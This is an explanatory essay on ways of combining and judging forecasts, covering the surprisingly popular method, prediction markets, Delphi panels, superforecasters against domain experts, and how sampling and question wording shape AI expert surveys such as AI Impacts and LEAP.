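Prelec and colleagues explain the method with a simple model. Suppose 60% of people would vote yes if the capital were Harrisburg and 90% would if it were Philadelphia. Suppose also that people know these percentages but not which city is the capital, and that they start out thinking each city equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone whose hunch is yes then gives Philadelphia a 60% chance and expects 78% of people to vote yes. Someone whose hunch is no gives it a 20% chance and expects 66%. The average prediction depends on how many people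 have each hunch.

| The true capital | Actual yes votes | Average prediction of yes votes | More popular than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | 60% | 73% | No |
| Philadelphia | 90% | 77% | Yes |

The majority votes yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is correct each time. People's predictions of the yes vote always lie between 60% and 90%, so the actual yes vote must fall below them in one case and above them in the other.

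Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The method also helped with expensive art. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for each of them.

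AI forecasting has such minorities. Staff who have tested an unreleased model may know that it can do something most people consider years away, and may also know that most people will answer "no". "Yes" could then be surprisingly popular even if it lost badly. The method also works on questions that may never resolve, which prediction markets can't handle.

Questions about future events are harder for the surprisingly popular method than questions about state capitals, because often nobody knows the answer yet. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) applied the method to a season of American football. After correcting a coding error, Lee and colleagues found that it picked the winner in 170 of 256 games, slightly worse than the most common pick among the same self-described experts. In one game, the method chose the Cleveland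 Browns, who lost, because participants expected 20% of people to choose them and 22% did, a difference that may be only noise.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) found small gains from the method when participants knew the subject. The 2018 US election results below come from people who did well on a political knowledge quiz, and the basketball results come mostly from members of online fan and betting forums. The last column gives the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight.

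| Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, students with the most football knowledge | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method also gives an answer rather than a probability. Prelec and colleagues warn that it can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading. On controversial subjects, people could manipulate the result by predicting low support for the answer they want to win.

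### Prediction markets and scored polls

In a prediction market, each trade moves the price, so the price combines traders' forecasts without an analyst. Successful traders gain influence because they have more to stake on later trades. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, a formula combines them, and each person's probabilities are scored when the question resolves.

The largest early experiment, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), compared prediction markets with prediction polls over two seasons of the geopolitical tournament, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people to trade in a market, answer polls alone or answer polls in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

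Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the average, the team polls outperformed the market, especially in the early stages of long-running questions.

Atanasov and colleagues repeated the comparison on 136 questions in the tournament's last season and added superforecasters. They also used a different kind of market. In an ordinary auction, a trader needs someone to take the other side, but here a computer program always offered a price and adjusted it by a formula after each trade. For example, buying 100 "yes" contracts moved the implied probability from 50% to about 60%. In an earlier season, this design had been more accurate than an auction, particularly when few people were trading.

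The scores below use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, though lower is still better.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (over 400 in each) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 and 139) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of forecasters mattered more. Superforecasters scored about 21% better than ordinary forecasters, although their groups were only about a third as large. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 15% better than the ordinary forecasters' answers combined with the full formula, which gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster. The comparison between markets and polls is less reliable for the superforecasters, because the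 researchers did not assign them at random and some chose their own system.

Using markets and polls together may be better still. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that market prices combined with people's stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone, evidently because the prices did not reflect everything people knew.

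Results from forecasting companies need more caution. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the company's superforecasters with Polymarket prices on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. The comparison covers 1,756 daily forecasts, but many of them concern the same few meetings, so the effective sample is much smaller.

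### Open discussion and the Delphi method

Discussion can partly replace extremizing. If the two forecasters with different clues tell each other what they found, both should move from 70% to 84.5%, and their plain average will be right. An analyst who then doubled the log-odds would count the same evidence twice and reach 96.7%.

*Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) notes that most studies have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information before making their judgments. In an open meeting, people may defer to whoever is senior or speaks first, and keep quiet about evidence that nobody else has mentioned.

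Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange evidence without social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave for unusually high or low ones. The experts revise their forecasts in private, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The final forecast is usually the median of the last round's answers.

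Anonymity in a Delphi panel stops a famous professor's estimate from counting for more than a student's, but it doesn't broaden the panel's evidence. The panellists' answers may converge only because they are tired of disagreeing with the group. The method is also slow, and its results depend on how well the facilitator summarises the arguments.

The tournament's team polls fell between a meeting and a Delphi panel. Members could discuss the questions freely, but each submitted an individual forecast and the team did not have to agree. The polls' success suggests that forecasters can benefit from discussion without having to reach a consensus.

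### One survey, several headline dates

Combining forecasts of when something will happen takes an extra step, because each person has a range of dates in mind. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers give three points on that range. Some give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and others give the probability that it will happen by each of three set years. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves.

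Averaging the years people give doesn't work, because a few give enormous numbers. When the 2023 survey asked how long it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. The survey paper therefore averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year, and used curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's points.

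The survey had separate questions about the automation of all tasks and of all occupations. The two questions are very similar, so Adamczewski also pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight. The table compares the dates by which the combined forecast reaches each probability.

| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
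| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The survey's published 50% date for occupations was 2116, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation. The pooled date of 2073 comes from the same answers, but it is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 for tasks and 43 years earlier than the published date for occupations.

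Curve fitting explains very little of the shift in the 50% date. The original curves sometimes distorted individual answers badly. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers implied 99.98%. Even so, replacing the curves hardly changed the combined result. Most of the shift comes from pooling the two questions, since the mean and the median give similar 50% dates for each question separately.

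The choice between mean and median matters more for the early and late dates. At early dates, most researchers give automation a very low chance, but a few high answers pull the mean up, so it reaches 20% sooner than the median. At late dates, most consider automation nearly certain, but a few sceptics pull the mean down, so it reaches 80% much later than the median. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better and calls the mean a reasonable option.

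Adamczewski recommends reporting a range of dates and showing how much the researchers disagree. In the pooled results, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, but the middle half of the researchers' probabilities runs from 1% to 60%.

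## Generalist forecasters and specialists outside AI

Combining forecasts cannot supply knowledge that the forecasters lack, and long experience in a field does not always make people better at predicting it. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expert skill is real but develops only under certain conditions.

### When experience produces skill

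The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in professional judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who made very good snap decisions. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must contain cues that regularly precede particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

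Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirm it, using signs, a few of which are the opposite of those in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, buyers would already have pushed up their prices. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and felt the patient's tongue to check. His hunches came true because he did not wash his hands and was spreading the disease.

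In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The livestock judges' success fits Perry-Coste's complaint that people in the cattle trade had done most of the guessing at Plymouth.

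Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud, just as weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, so a person's job title is a poor guide to how well they will forecast a particular event. Their confidence is also a poor guide, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

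Experts also apply their knowledge inconsistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The researcher then fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's diagnoses. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it gave the same diagnosis whenever the test results were the same. Averaging several experts' judgements removes some of this inconsistency.

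Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick judgements, but the slower reasoning that most forecasters use also needs feedback. Someone with an elaborate theory of why governments fall can't tell whether it works until they have compared its predictions with what happened to many governments. Political experts rarely made such comparisons before the psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring their forecasts.

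### *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock ran small forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003 and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most had a doctorate and that the group averaged 12 years' experience.

On a typical question, the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth in a country being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Counts of the forecasts vary. Tetlock's summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, gives 28,000 predictions, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361, probably because it counts each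 of the three probabilities separately.

Tetlock compared the experts with several alternatives.

| Alternative | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Giving all three outcomes an equal chance | Barely better |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Assuming that recent trends continue | Worse |
| More sophisticated statistical models | Much worse |

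In Tetlock's book, the "dilettantes" who did as well as the specialists were themselves experts, forecasting outside their own field. Many people misremember the book as showing that amateurs match experts, as technicalities and colleagues found when they went back to it after publishing their review for the consultancy Arb. Kahneman and Klein make a similar mistake when they write that Tetlock's experts were no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", since the undergraduates, who come closest to that description, did terribly.

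The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and others foxes, who piece together many smaller ideas. Foxes were better forecasters. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

But the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs with rival theories made large errors in opposite directions, so averaging improved their accuracy more.

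Foxes also had a weakness. Tetlock asked some experts to divide a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to total 100%, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan defends the experts. Tetlock's book left out questions that experts would have considered too easy, so it tested them mainly on matters where they disagreed. It shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are wrong about what their field has settled. This is a fair objection to using the book against expertise in general. It matters less when choosing a forecaster, since people seldom need a forecast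 of something every specialist already agrees on.

Tetlock also could not compare experts with superforecasters in the book, because he had no group of amateurs with a record of accurate forecasts. Nearly all of his questions resolved within five years. The experts were filling in surveys with little at stake, so they may often have given the first answer that came to mind.

### ACE and the Good Judgment Project

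Tetlock's results attracted the attention of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 it ran ACE, the geopolitical tournament in which Baron, Atanasov and their colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts. Five university-based teams competed on about 500 questions, such as whether the president of Venezuela would resign by a given date. Most of the questions resolved within a year. Like Tetlock, the organisers left out easy questions. They chose ones for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

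The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. It recruited thousands of volunteers online. They were generalists, but they were not representative of the public. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that their average age was 40, 83% were men, and 57% had postgraduate training.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports evidence that training, teamwork and tracking the best performers improve accuracy.

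The training took about an hour, and researchers randomly chose who received it. It taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning a group of similar past events. To forecast whether a president will resign this year, for example, they might first work out how often presidents in similar trouble resign within a year, then adjust for the details of the case. Trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, so extra effort may explain part of the benefit. Of the lessons forecasters recorded using, only reference classes were significantly associated with better forecasts.

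Teams, whose members could discuss the questions, were on average 23% more accurate than individuals working alone.

Each year the project also picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams for the following year. About 70% kept that status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

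People at the top of a ranking usually slip back the next year, because some of their success was luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not slip back in either of two consecutive years. Their scores could still have been partly luck, because they had also gained more capable teammates, which may have made up for any luck they lost.

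*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more. Superforecasters are therefore generalists who forecast many subjects and tend to know something about them.

The differences in skill were large. The tournament used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the second year, guessing at random would have scored 0.53, while the best individual scored 0.14. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before a question closed than ordinary forecasters were 100 days before.

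### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The claim became the best-known evidence that amateurs can beat experts, though Tetlock's summary repeats it with the qualifier "reportedly".

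People who cite a source for the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Their data can't have been the whole basis for Ignatius's column, because fewer than a fifth of their 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. One commenter on the Arb review says that someone leaked early results to Ignatius. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, suggest in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that he may have seen the previous year's results, but they do not know.

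Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on the same questions inside a classified system. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% better.

That method, called "all surveys logit", pooled the latest forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and promising test results, then extremized the average. The Arb review originally credited the result to superforecasters. When a commenter objected, Arb first defended that description, then asked Good Judgment, which confirmed that the comparison had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Arb then corrected the review.

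The choice of method mattered so much that the project's volunteers could win, draw or lose against the analysts.

| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best algorithm | 34.7% better |

The closest like-for-like comparison is between the two prediction markets, where the volunteers had little or no advantage. They still did well to match people who could read classified reports. Arb expects that running the analysts' own forecasts through the algorithm would close much of the gap, which is plausible, but nobody has tried it.

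Commenters suggested other explanations. The volunteers received gift cards, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. A classified market also has few participants, which makes its prices less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of about 20 algorithms after seeing the results. This probably made little difference, because several others scored within 2% of it.

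The scoring rule may also have mattered. It averaged each question's daily scores, so each day counted for more if an event happened early and closed the question. Poll forecasters could therefore improve their scores by reporting slightly higher probabilities than they believed for events that might happen at any time. The two markets' rewards did not create this incentive.

Good Judgment replied with an indirect comparison. In the tournament's final year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between that market's accuracy and that of all surveys logit. If the same had been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have comfortably beaten the analysts' market. This is some evidence in the superforecasters' favour, but it relies on a different year's questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that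 they have no direct comparison and no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. They chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have traded on the price of the rouble. The result is therefore weak evidence about domain experts.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with the intelligence agencies' written reports. Five other analysts read the reports and turned phrases such as "a fair chance" into probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate. In a commentary, *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) pointed out that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate readings of the reports, with a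 correlation of 0.98. The readers' average Brier scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the study may have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the reports' accuracy.

### Panels against panels

Arb searched for studies that compared forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

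The best study they found was the disease-forecasting project by Sell and colleagues, in which 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases. Experienced forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension was the only study to compare the combined forecasts of a crowd of forecasters and a crowd of experts. The forecasters' Brier score was about 3% better. If the experts had scored 0.200, the forecasters would have scored 0.194, a difference that could easily disappear with another set of questions.

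Economists have also tested how well people predict the results of experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid online workers to press two keys alternately under 15 different incentives. They asked 208 academics to predict the number of key presses under each incentive. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. As a group, they predicted the numbers better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. Senior and frequently cited academics did no better than their colleagues.

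Whether experts forecast better than non-experts can therefore depend on what the question asks for. An employer who wants to know which of two bonuses will work better might do as well to ask the staff as to ask a professor, but should probably ask the professor how much extra work a bonus will produce.

Researchers have also forecast which published findings will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, had psychologists trade on such outcomes. The market prices favoured the correct result for 71% of 41 studies, compared with 58% for a survey of the same traders. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave plain descriptions of 27 studies to people without a background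 in the field. These participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The two projects used different studies, so these percentages can't show how large the psychologists' advantage is. The improvement from 59% to 67% suggests that part of the advantage comes from information an outsider can quickly absorb.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

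Most of these tests lasted months. A few of Tetlock's questions from 1988 and 1997 ran for 25 years, and the last of them could not be fully resolved until 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change.

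The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasts a reasonable chance of success. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 took part, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes. They gave probabilities for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The table shows Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, averaged across all three periods. The last column shows the score from using the overall frequency of change as the probability for every forecast, although nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

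| Subject | Specialists | Others | Stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The nuclear specialists' error was about 40% lower than the others'. Both groups were well calibrated, so the specialists' advantage came mostly from distinguishing countries that would test a bomb from those that would not. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the risk, since a greater danger makes their field look more important. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so less.

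On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance. These questions were harder for everyone, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast.

The nuclear result is encouraging for specialists, but it rests on little evidence, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. The researchers had 126 forecasting questions on the subject only because they asked about the same countries for several periods, and in two different years. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, and it would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. The study also compared average individual scores, so it doesn't settle whether the specialists' combined forecast would have beaten the generalists'.

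The participants had little time, and the answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. Long periods create a further difficulty, because people are poor at working out how risk accumulates. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century. A forecaster who adds the yearly chances would say 100%, and one who averages them would say 1%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about next year and still give very different answers about the distant future.

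### Where each group has won

Specialists have done best when the outcome depends on technical facts that change slowly and that few outsiders know. Building a nuclear bomb takes uranium or plutonium, equipment and years of work, and people who study nuclear programmes may know which countries are close. But a border can move because of a single election or invasion, and specialists can't tell from the history of the dispute when that will happen.

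Generalists have done best in conditions like those of ACE, where many questions resolved quickly and scores showed who was good at answering them. The questions also covered so many countries that no specialist could know more than a few of the subjects well. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment says in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that superforecasters add little when good public probabilities already exist, as they do for oil prices, or when the important information is secret.

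Forecasting skill and subject expertise can also be combined. Arb gives a 33% chance that it is fairly easy to become a top forecaster, and that an expert with basic training who forecasts regularly could match the best. Hatch, commenting on Arb's review, rejected the idea of a contest between superforecasters and experts and argued for using them together wherever possible.

For AI, the review suggests looking for capable machine-learning researchers who are keen to forecast, and selecting them by their results. Technical knowledge may be more useful for forecasting AI than for forecasting geopolitics, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work. The review gives this view a probability of only 40%.

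## How sampling and wording shape surveys of AI experts

Few machine-learning researchers have a long record of scored forecasts, so organizers of AI expert surveys usually choose people based on their publications or workplace. Many of the figures quoted in debates about AI come from two projects. Their results depend on who answers, and changing the wording of a question sometimes shifts the results by decades.

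### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The project surveyed authors from leading machine-learning venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

For the largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five major conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. In a pilot, they offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

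That response rate is low for a survey in general but not for one of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. The same analysis suggests a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2022 survey, which went to authors from only two of the conferences, had a response rate of 17%.

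Inviting every author stops the organisers from favouring people they agree with, but it misses anyone who did not publish in those venues that year, probably including many company researchers whose work is secret. Among those invited, authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, women at 66%, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%.

The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

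| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

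The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of experts, called LEAP, repeatedly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Because the institute chose whom to approach, even a high response rate would not make the panel representative of everyone who works on AI.

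LEAP also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that status in ACE, the geopolitical tournament, and the rest through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age can't correct for their greater interest in forecasting. As a partial check, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected faster AI progress than the other.

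Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three LEAP surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts, while the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes. The extra time probably produces more careful answers, but it may also put off the busiest experts. LEAP's organisers prefer questions they can eventually score, so that they can reward accuracy, whereas AI Impacts pays people for taking part, whatever they answer.

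The panel's main advantage is that it can show how the same people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its eighth survey in April 2026.

### Every task or every occupation

In all three AI Impacts surveys, the date by which machines could do every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date by which they could do every task. This gap is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

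Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, to 1,714 and 774 people in 2023, so the two groups should have held similar views. Adamczewski's reanalysis, which combined the answers differently, also found a large gap between the two groups' answers.

The questions also differed in other ways. AI Impacts told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last machines could replace. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. The most common answers for the last job were in computing and mathematics,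 followed by science, so many respondents chose work much like their own.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possible explanations from their tests of the questions. People may think of physical work when they imagine an occupation but not a task. They may also estimate when employers will replace workers, even though both questions are only about what machines will be able to do. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

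Another difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. This may be because people avoid extreme answers, since reluctance to name distant years makes dates earlier and reluctance to state high probabilities makes them later. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the answers to both formats, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

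A third method produced an estimate close to the estimate for tasks. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

Wording also affected answers about risk. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other researchers gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

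These results suggest that many respondents did not have a date or probability in mind before they read the question. They knew from their work how AI systems are built and how quickly their own area was moving, but they had little practice turning that knowledge into a forecast. Grace and colleagues similarly describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, though they still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make informed guesses.

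The surveys may be better at showing changes in opinion than at predicting a date, since a distortion caused by wording should affect each survey in roughly the same way. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The newly added conferences do not explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample. But the direction of a change can also depend on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

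### LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute wrote in its November 2025 report that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

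The experts had answered a different question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its own panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. This is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger separates three questions that the report had mixed up:

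- How likely is rapid progress? The main text presented the result this way.
- How likely is it that panelists will choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question this way.
- What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? This is what LEAP asked.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not, since people will disagree about what they have seen. Her best estimate of the share is

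0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20% = 34%

So an expert who believes 23% should answer 34%. The calculation also works in reverse. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens and b is the share who will choose it anyway, an answer s implies that

p = (s − b)/(a − b)

The table shows what three experts who all answer 23% might believe.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
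|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The answer equals the expert's own probability when she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, but otherwise it can be much higher or lower. Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), compares it to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

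The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the 34% calculated above. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the share she expects in the more likely case.

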